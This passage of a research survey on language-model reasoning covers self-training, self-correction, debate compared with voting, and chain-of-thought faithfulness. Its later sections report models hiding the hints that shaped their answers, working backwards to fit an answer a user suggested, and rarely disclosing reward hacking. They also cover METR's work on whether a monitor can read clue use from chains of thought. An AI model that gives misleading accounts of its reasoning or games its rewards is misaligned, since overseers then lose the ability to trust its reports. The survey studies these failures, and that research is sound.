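On CommonsenseQA, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% this way and 68.8% without the hints. The same model scored 60.0% when fine-tuned to give only answers.

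The loop depends on outside feedback, since someone has to supply the right answers. Like R1-Zero's reward, it checks only the answer, so wrong reasoning can pass. With five options, a blind guess passes the filter one time in five. When the researchers let the model answer more randomly to collect more chains, more of the right answers came with wrong reasoning, and on arithmetic the model's written steps became meaningless.

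The comparison with the model that scored 60.0% combines two possible benefits. The STaR model may have learned something lasting from its explanations, but it also writes out its reasoning before every test answer, which the other model doesn't do. To separate the two benefits, one would have to test both models when they answer directly.

Jiaxin Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, did so, and without an answer key. They had the 540-billion-parameter PaLM write 32 chains for each training question, took the most common answer as correct, and trained the model on the chains that reached it. Half the training examples showed the chain and half showed only the answer. A control model trained on the answers alone. These are the scores on GSM8K:

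| Training | Answering directly | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 56.5% |
| Its own answers | 23.6% | 61.6% |
| Its own answers and chains | 32.2% | 73.5% |

Training on the chains improved direct answers by 8.6 points more than training on the answers alone. This is good evidence of a lasting change, because the model writes nothing before a direct answer. When the model was trained without an answer key, the training signal came from extra attempts. A vote among 32 chains already scored 74.4% before this training, so the model mostly learned to do in one chain what had previously taken 32. It also improved beyond that, since a vote among the trained model's chains scored 82.1%.

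Explanations can also help when the learner doesn't write them. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to move around a virtual room and pick the odd one out of four objects. After each choice, a program explained why it was right or wrong, for instance that the object was the only green one. Agents that also had to predict these explanations learned to pick correctly over 90% of the time. In the three-dimensional version, agents that learned from rewards alone stayed near chance. The agents needed no explanations at test time, so training must have changed their internal states permanently.

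These explanations added outside information, because they named the feature that mattered. In another experiment, the right object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents whose explanations mentioned only shape later chose by shape more than 85% of the time. Agents also did better when they predicted the explanations than when they received them as input.

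In *Learning by Self-Explaining*, Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) had image classifiers produce their own explanations. In one version, a classifier marks the pixels that most affected its decision, and a second network, the critic, tries to name the object from those marks alone. Training rewards the classifier both for correct labels and for marks that the critic can use. With 3,000 handwritten digits to learn from, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.3%. When the critic guessed at random, accuracy was 93.1%, so the gain depended on useful feedback, not just on the additional training signal. With all 60,000 digits, the method lowered accuracy slightly, from 98.7% to 98.0%.

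The gains were larger when the training images contained a misleading clue away from the digit. Once the clue was gone, ordinary training scored 63.5% and training with explanations scored 79.0%. But when the clue was the colour of the digit, the marks looked the same whether the classifier had used the colour or the shape. Training with explanations then did much worse than ordinary training, scoring 46.0% against 87.2% when both were given some images without the clue.

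Most of these explanations were pixel maps or logical statements. Only one version used sentences. In a single training run, it brought a model that answers questions about pictures to 85.73%, compared with 85.05% for ordinary fine-tuning. A separate language model had picked the best explanations, so this small gain relied on outside help.

### Answering, reviewing and answering again

Two methods from 2023 made it popular to have models review their own work. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it, perhaps several times. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that fails a task writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. Both papers reported large improvements.

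Jie Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that the improvements came from using the answer key. In the Reflexion experiments on exam-style questions, the software checked each answer against the key and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated such experiments with and without the key, allowing up to two reviews per question.

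| Model and task | First answer | After review, with answer key | After review, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

On multiple-choice questions, using the answer key to rule out a wrong choice narrows the options considerably. CommonsenseQA has five options, so if a model's first choice is wrong, two different random guesses among the other four will include the right answer half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers. It would raise GPT-4's from 82% to 91%, well above the 85.5% it reached by reviewing, presumably because GPT-4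 often kept its first answer.

An agent can properly use outside feedback when the task itself provides it. A programmer's tests show whether code runs, and a game shows whether a move has won. A note about the failure may then help the agent choose what to try next. Feedback on an exam question requires the answer key, and someone who has the key doesn't need the model to answer the question.

### When a review pays

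Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly. The review then spoils a share $h$ of the right answers and repairs a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Accuracy after the review is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)f$$

Take a model that is right 80% of the time and spoils 5% of its right answers, which leaves 76%. If it repairs 15% of its wrong answers, it gains back 3 points and ends at 79%, lower than it started. If it repairs 30%, it gains 6 points and ends at 82%. The review breaks even when

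$$f = h \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}$$

which here is 20%. The better the model, the harder this becomes, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair.

| Accuracy before the review | Share of wrong answers it must repair if it spoils 5% of right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | More than all of them |

GPT-4 scored 95.5% on GSM8K before review. If review had made 5% of its right answers wrong, its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every mistake. An answer key makes such a difference because it makes $h$ zero, so accuracy can't fall.

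After one review, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have changed almost half of its right answers, or more, to wrong ones. Jie Huang's team suggests that the wrong options in this test are often somewhat relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed its answer on about a quarter of the questions, but accuracy fell by only 1.2 points because it spoiled only slightly more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

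To correct a wrong answer, a model has to notice the mistake and then find the right answer. Noticing the mistake seems to be a large part of the difficulty. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes research in which leading models of the time couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. Models also change their answers under pressure. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), performance dropped when a user challenged the model's answer, although a challenge alone doesn't show whether the answer is right.

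Jie Huang's team slightly overstates its results in saying that accuracy fell for every model on every task, since GPT-4's HotpotQA score was unchanged after one review. Some of the losses are also tiny. With one of the review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one answer on a 200-question test. For the strongest models, the evidence better supports the claim that reviewing didn't help than the claim that it did harm. Reviewing clearly harmed Llama-2, whose accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

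### The same effort spent differently

Reviewing an answer once takes three model calls, one each to answer, criticise and answer again. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K with this method. A slightly older version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer and 82.5% when the final answer was chosen by a vote among three answers.

The researchers made a similar comparison for debate, in which three copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. One round of debate takes six responses and scored 83.2%, while a vote among six independent answers scored 85.3%. With a second round, which makes nine responses in total, debate scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine answers scored 88.2%. So debate beats a single answer, but apparently because it collects several attempts. Reading the others' arguments may even reduce the benefit, if copies adopt a confident mistake that they would otherwise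 have voted against.

Voting works if right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones do, and it doesn't require the model to judge any of them. This explains how a model can improve by training on its own majority answers and still fail to correct itself when it rereads one of them.

One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write a text that includes a long list of given concepts. The gain on this task came from fuller instructions, which the user could have given at the start. Madaan and colleagues reported that refinement raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%, and Jie Huang's team got a rise from 53.0% to 61.1% with the same prompts. But the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang's team put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and refinement lowered this to 75.1%.

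### Models trained to correct themselves

The "yet" in the title of Jie Huang's paper was sensible, since all the models in it date from 2023 or earlier. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) soon argued for the opposite conclusion. Since then, companies have trained reasoning models that review their own work in their chains of thought.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly improve self-review where prompting couldn't. When the chain of thought contains both an attempt and its review, and the reward depends on the final answer, training favours reviews that fix mistakes, which pushes $f$ up, and discourages reviews that spoil correct work, which pushes $h$ down. R1-Zero began to check its work when trained with this kind of reward.

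The evidence that these reviews help is encouraging but indirect. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model trained on R1's chains rarely followed the errors that Jia and Mu inserted, and Wang and Reid found that checking was more common in the longer chains that succeeded. Neither result shows how often reviews corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones. The same reward also raises $a$, the accuracy of the first attempt, so a better final score doesn't show that the model has become better at reviewing. To find out, researchers would have to record the answer just before and just after each review.

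Translation may be a task where even a trained model gains little from reviewing its work. In Rajaee and colleagues' work, revision rarely improved drafts by much, and forcing reasoning models to think for longer made their translations worse. The formula predicts both results for a model with little left to correct.

### Replacing the record with a summary

An agent that runs programs and reads files for hours can accumulate more text than its model can take in. The software must then either cut off the oldest part of the record (truncation) or have the model write a reflective summary and continue from that.

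A summary can be as good as the full record if everything that matters later depends only on the current state. In the five-box problem, the last row of the table gives the combined result of all the swaps so far. After six hundred swaps, an agent could discard the list, keep only that row and continue without loss. But the row doesn't show where the coin was after the third swap. Whoever writes a summary has to guess which questions will come up, and may leave out details from the record that are needed to answer an unexpected one.

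Small distortions matter as much as omissions. A summary of the café booking might read "taxi to café, 12:45", which looks complete but has lost the word "by", so the agent that books the taxi may repeat the mistake GPT-3.5 made. A model that makes a mistake in a chain of thought can still go back to the question and the earlier steps, but once a summary has replaced the record, the model no longer has the evidence against the mistake.

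Losses also build up if an agent writes each new summary from the last one. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 20 rewrites is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An agent can avoid this by writing important details to a file once and leaving them unchanged.

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 41.0% on the booking conversations when it wrote a summary first, which was better than with no preparation but 3.5 points below its score with line-by-line explanations. The researchers think a summary can omit finer details that the task needs. However, the model still had the whole conversation and was instructed to use it along with the summary. An agent that has only the summary can't look up what is missing, and would probably do worse.

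A fair test of reflective summaries needs several comparisons, much like the four texts that Ballon and colleagues put before the same answer.

| What the model reads instead of the summary | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The full record | What the summary loses or distorts |
| The latest part of the record, cut to the same length | Whether summarising is better than forgetting |
| Nothing from the earlier work | Whether the earlier work matters for the rest of the task |
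| A summary of a different task | Whether any text of that kind helps |

A model won't necessarily do better with the full record than with a summary, because it may overlook a detail in a very long text that a good summary would make easier to find. Writing the summary also uses extra tokens, so a fair comparison with truncation should let the truncated agent use as many extra tokens on the task.

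### Notes between attempts

Some agents, such as Reflexion, keep notes from one attempt or task to the next. Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, show how hard it is to tell what the notes contribute. GPT-4 answered 49 of 100 questions correctly at first. It then had up to two more attempts at the others, with feedback on its failures, and the answer key was used to stop it once it was right. It corrected 10 of its 51 wrong answers, which raised its total to 59.

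Perhaps the feedback helped, but extra attempts alone could have done the same. The researchers ran GPT-4 at a setting where it draws its tokens at random, so a second attempt can differ from the first. If a fresh attempt at a failed question succeeds with probability $r$, two attempts repair a share

$$1 - (1-r)^2$$

of the failures. Setting this equal to 10/51 gives an $r$ of about 10%. So if GPT-4 gets one in ten of these questions right when it simply tries again, the feedback contributed nothing. A control group with the same number of attempts, the same answer key and no feedback would settle the matter. Without the key, GPT-4 ended at 43, six below where it started.

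Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write worked examples once and reread them before each new question, much as an agent rereads its notes. The examples raised its scores almost as much when the reasoning in them supported wrong answers. An agent's notes could likewise help by reminding it of the format and general approach, even if their lessons were false. Researchers could test this by reversing the lessons and seeing whether the agent does worse.

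## Whether the text can be read as a record of how the answer was reached

A chain of thought can lead a model to the right answer without showing what decided it, just as an agent's notes might help it even if the lessons in them were false. Good results therefore don't establish that the text is faithful. Cutting a chain short or inserting an error tests only whether the answer depends on the text, which can still leave out something important. To detect an omission, researchers have to know about an influence on the answer in advance and then check whether it appears in the text. Psychologists used this method with people long before language models existed.

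### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one study, researchers posing as consumer surveyors in a shopping mall asked passers-by to compare four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to prefer the right-most pair, favouring it over the left-most by four to one, according to *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a popular account of the research. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

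The preference for the right may not be general. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people choosing among similar things preferred the middle. But the argument requires only that something people didn't report influenced their choices.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by giving reasons that seem plausible, rather than by observing what went on in their minds. Their claim doesn't cover thinking aloud.

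The stockings experiment shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not whether it influenced any particular shopper. About a quarter of them would have chosen the right-most pair even if position had made no difference, and those people were right to deny its influence. Models are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can give the same model the same question with and without the influence.

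A shopper who said that the right-most pair felt finer wasn't necessarily making it up. Position may have affected her choice by making the last pair seem best as she looked along the row, in which case her explanation was true but incomplete. The same possibility complicates the experiments on models.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested language models on sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, as described in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a critical essay on this research. The feature affected the models' answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

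One such feature is the order of the answer options. Suppose a prompt begins with several solved multiple-choice questions whose options a researcher has reordered so that the right answer is always A. The model may then choose A on a new question that it would otherwise have answered with C, and write a paragraph arguing that A fits the facts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) lists repeated answer choices like these among the hints researchers have used.

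In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the idea to reasoning models. They used six kinds of hint. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes some of them:

- a remark that a Stanford professor says the answer is A
- data attached to the question that gives an answer
- a message saying that the model has unauthorised access to the system, followed by an answer

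The researchers compared each model's answers with and without the hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they took this as a sign that it had used the hint, and checked whether its chain of thought disclosed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For potentially harmful hints, such as the one about unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models still disclosed hints more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, their counterparts without reasoning training.

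A change of answer doesn't prove that the model used the hint, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose that on 100 questions a model switches to the hinted option 25 times, and would have switched to it 5 times if asked again without a hint. Then 5 of the 25 changes have nothing to do with the hint, and the model has nothing to disclose in those cases. If it mentions the hint in 5 of the other 20, its disclosure rate is 25%, rather than the 20% found by counting all 25 changes. Anthropic tried to correct for changes unrelated to the hint, and the error would have to be far larger than in this example to turn 25% into a high rate.

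When Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't disclose the hint, its chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 when it did. The Decoder takes this to mean that the model put effort into a misleading justification. Question difficulty could explain both the length and the nondisclosure more simply, because models disclosed hints less often on harder questions and usually write more on them. But the lengths do make it unlikely that the model left out the hint because it ran out of space.

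With further reinforcement learning, disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. A reward like R1-Zero's gives a model nothing extra for mentioning a hint, so there is little reason to expect such training to produce full disclosure. Models that had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of their answers disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

Most users don't plant hints in their prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in response to ordinary prompts and found it at fairly low rates. They expect it to matter anyway, because people increasingly use models in long exchanges, or have them produce many answers and pick the best.

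### What silence about a hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. A network's computation is spread over many layers and tokens, so a single sequence of words has to leave some of it out. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly.

The researchers first repeated the usual test on three small open models, with three kinds of hint: the Stanford professor, attached data containing the answer, and black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. They then replaced each of those chains with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. They also trained the model to unlearn one written step at a time and asked the question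 again without a chain. For Llama-3.2-3B, this changed the answer for at least half of the chains they could test.

Zaman and Srivastava count these chains as faithful by other standards, but replacing a chain with dots measures whether the chain affects the answer. A model could write a one-sided argument for the professor's answer, depend on every word of it, and still mislead the reader about why it favoured that answer.

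Their next experiment comes closer to the question. If a model leaves the hint out for lack of space, they reasoned, it should mention the hint in some chains when it writes many. They had each model write 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of chains that led to the hinted answer, and $c$ is how many of those mentioned the hint. With 16 chains and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. The chance hardly rose with the other hints.

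But this number rises with more chains for any model that ever mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in one chain out of ten would score over 80% with 16 chains, because $1 - 0.9^{16}$ is about 0.81. A user who reads one chain would still find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten. Writing more chains also doesn't give any single chain more space. Zaman and Srivastava argue that, if the models were faithful only by chance, the number should have risen for every kind of hint. But it would stay almost flat for hints that the models hardly ever mentioned. If a model mentions a hint in one chain out of a thousand, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is 1.6%.

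The researchers used another language model to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint, and it did this poorly. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but that rate is easy to reach when most chains don't mention the hint. Only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. When the researchers repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on chains that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held. They don't report a similar check for the experiment with many chains, where false positives matter more. If the judge wrongly marked 5% of the chains that don't mention the hint, a set of 16 such chains would have a 56% chance of including at least one it had marked.

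The best evidence in the paper comes from separating two ways a hint can affect the answer. The hint can act directly, when the model reads it just before answering, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava measured both effects by mixing prompts and chains of thought. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method.

| Prompt | Chain | Probability of the hinted answer |
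|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 40% |

Adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original chain raises the probability by 20 points, which is the direct effect. Swapping in the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it by 30 points, which is the indirect effect. In symbols, with $x$ the plain prompt, $x_h$ the prompt with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the chains written after each,

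$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the researchers used only chains that didn't mention the hint. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect. The attached-data hint acted mostly directly, while the black-squares hint acted mostly through the chain. But when Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was given the attached data, the chains it wrote made the hinted answer less likely.

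So the chains helped determine the answer. As with the shopper's impression that the last pair felt finer, the hidden influence worked through the stated reasons. But this doesn't rule out rationalization, because a model that produced arguments to support the professor's answer would also write a chain that makes that answer more likely. To understand why the model changed its answer, a reader still needs to know about the professor's.

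### When the model can't do without the text

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, accepts that readers shouldn't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it examines whether the text contains enough to tell what a model is doing. The model has no reason to write about a hint such as "the answer is A", which takes no working out, but if a hint takes several steps to decipher, the model has to write them down to use it.

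Tomek Korbak and colleagues drew a similar distinction in a 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought. A model may write out its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise, or only out of a habit it learned in training. The habit may change with the next round of training, whereas the need lasts as long as the model can't do the task internally.

To test this, METR first repeated one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions, which let a model guess, with hard mathematics problems that had whole-number answers, and kept only those the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model solved such a problem after seeing a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey that eats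 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, with a note that the target answer is the puzzle's solution (11) plus 4, which makes 15.

For each clue, METR estimated how likely each model was to decipher it without a chain of thought. It counted a clue as trivial if that probability was 99% or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic's evaluation were trivial for every model.

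METR also used two standards of faithfulness. On the strict one, the model has to acknowledge that it used a clue. On the relaxed one, it is enough to show the main steps of the reasoning. METR illustrates the difference with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the model writes | Strict standard | Relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|
| It saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7 to get 23 | Fails | Passes |
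| An image seems to indicate 23 (the clue is in an image) | Passes | Passes |
| Divine inspiration reveals that the answer is 23 | Fails | Fails |

The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with complicated clues, but they almost never failed the relaxed standard when they needed to write out their reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it thinks even those may have been labelling errors.

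The result shows that, for these models and clues, a reader could follow the working. This is partly expected, since the working had to be somewhere in the text, but it didn't have to be readable.

The relaxed standard leaves out a good deal, though. A reader of the first chain in the table learns how the model got 23 but comes away believing the numbers came from a dream. That may be enough to notice odd behaviour but not nearly enough to learn where the answer came from.

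METR then gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem, the chain and the final output, and asked it whether the model that wrote the chain had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases in which the model had used one and 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It did about as well on clues the model could use without a chain, which suggests that a reader can tell from the text that a model used a clue even when the model doesn't say so.

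These figures depend on the setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use them. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The choice of problems made detection easier too. The models used clues on problems they couldn't solve and had no clues on problems they could, so the detector had to distinguish a failed attempt that ended in a sudden answer from a real solution. A clue that merely saved the model some work would presumably be harder to spot. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when few chains use clues. If one chain in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag it along with about 38 that didn't.

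Developers have since reported that written reasoning has become less informative in some newer models, so these rates may not hold for them.

### Adding 36 and 59

Hint experiments compare the text with an influence the researchers planted. Researchers can also check the text by examining the model's computation directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) looks for patterns of internal activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to concepts, and traces how these patterns affect one another.

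When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at the same time. One estimates the sum as somewhere near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 ends in 5. Claude then combines the two to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

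The model's explanation describes the method taught at school, and the answer is right, so nothing in the explanation would make a reader suspicious. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote but learned to do arithmetic by predicting the results, so the method it describes need not be the one it uses.

Claude gave the explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that chains of thought are false in the same way. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" and then used that line to get 95, the same words would have been a fair account of the main steps, though not of how the model worked out each small sum.

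In some of Anthropic's other examples, Claude wrote its steps before the answer. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it compute the square root of 64, as its text indicated. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. In a third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude's last step was going to be multiplying by 5, so it worked backwards and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to fit it.

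These three chains would have looked much alike to someone reading only the words. But the tracing is hard to do on a larger scale, since it took a few hours of work for a prompt of tens of words. It also captures only part of the computation, which matters most for the claimed calculation, because the model may have done something the method couldn't detect.

### What a model is ready to put into words

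The addition example raises the question of which parts of a model's processing it could report at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, addresses this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For every word in the vocabulary, the lens finds a pattern in the internal states that makes the model more likely to write that word, either now or later. It relies on an average:

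$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the internal state at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the state at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ alters $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens in a thousand texts. Averaging separates the output that a state generally makes more likely from the output it happens to lead to in one text.

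The researchers call the part of the internal state made up of such patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), only a few dozen concepts are active in the J-space at a time, and it accounts for less than a tenth of overall activity.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered 8 without writing "spider", but the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate fact, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. So the model used the intermediate fact and held it in a form it could have put into words.

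Other information affects the output without passing through the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude answered French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

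Line lengths gave an even clearer separation. Claude can continue a text and break each line at about the right width while no line length appears in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, a number appeared there and Claude answered 46. Replacing every number in the forties with one in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

After such a swap, the model's report about the text no longer matches how it uses the text. This mismatch took deliberate interference to produce, so it doesn't show how often the two differ in normal use. It does show that the report and the behaviour can rely on different internal states, so a sincere-looking report isn't a direct reading of whatever guided the behaviour.

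This work also gives some support to METR's position. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. The states it needs for multi-step reasoning seem to be largely the ones it can report. On (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for instance, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in that order across successive layers. Perhaps a model can report its intermediate results accurately even if it can't explain how it produced each one.

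But a model can be ready to report a concept without reporting it. The lens is also an approximation that mainly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, so the model may be able to describe concepts the lens misses.

### Explanations that make a prediction

Someone without access to a model's internal states can still test an explanation if it predicts what the model will do. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested such explanations in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026). The model first classifies a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. It then edits the text as little as possible so that its verdict would change, and classifies the edited version. If a model changes "the jokes are stale" to "the jokes are fresh" and then calls the review positive, its explanation passes the test.

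The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the verdict. They tested ten open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences from Camburu's e-SNLI. Faithfulness had a correlation of 0.87 with model size and rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, a gain of some 70 points, so the trend can't continue for much longer before reaching 100%.

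Larger models also made more of their edits to text that people had marked as evidence for the right label. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding what their own decisions rest on, but these models may just be better at writing a clearly negative review. Turning every compliment into a complaint would change the verdict of almost any competent model and requires no self-knowledge. One could test between these explanations by checking whether a model's edits are better at changing its own verdict than that of a different model of equal ability.

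This result is compatible with the 2023 finding that larger models depended less on their chains of thought. A model can identify which words in a review matter and classify the review without needing to write anything first.

The researchers also asked the models to name the key reasons for their verdict before making the edit. The edits became smaller and matched people's markings more closely, but they changed the verdict less often. Kalyvas and colleagues think the prompt led the models to choose words that look like evidence, whether or not the verdict depended on them. A person judging the explanations by reading them would therefore have preferred the ones that changed the verdict less often.

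### Records, partial accounts and plausible stories

Papers that use language models often treat the chain of thought as an explanation of the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) found that about 25% of papers did this on average, but the share was 38% (16 of 42) for papers on medical AI and 63% (17 of 27) for papers on autonomous systems. "Explanation" can mean several things here, and each meaning needs different evidence.

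| What someone claims about the text | What would support it |
|---|---|
| It is a complete record | An independent account of everything that affected the answer, with nothing important missing from the text |
| It is partial but informative | Cases where researchers know what the model did, and a measured rate at which readers can tell from the text |
| It is a plausible story | Evidence that the model reached the answer in another way |

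Methods for examining a large model's internal states capture only part of the computation, so nobody has the evidence to give a complete record of its reasoning. A program that checks every line of the written reasoning wouldn't provide that evidence either. In the maze experiments, a valid trace showed that the written search was correct, but not that the model had used it to find the route.

Anyone claiming that the text is informative has to specify what it reveals. On hard problems with whole-number answers, METR's detector could identify whether a model had used a clue. That result is little evidence about whether a reader could identify which symptom decided a diagnosis. The evidence has to come from tasks and models similar to those the claim covers, and include cases where the model did nothing unusual, so that researchers can count false alarms.

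The claim that a text is only a plausible story also needs evidence. The addition example provides it, because the researchers found that the model used a different method from the one it described. So does the cosine example, in which Claude worked backwards. A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence. It shows that readers can't rely on the model to mention that kind of influence, but some of the stated reasons may still have contributed to the answer.

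A doctor can test the reasons a model gives for a diagnosis without examining the network. She can remove one of the cited symptoms from her question and ask again in a new conversation. If the diagnosis changes, the symptom probably mattered, though she would also need to repeat the original question in case the answer varies between runs. If the diagnosis stays the same, the other symptoms may have been enough. If it stays the same after she has removed every cited symptom, something missing from the stated reasons is producing the answer.
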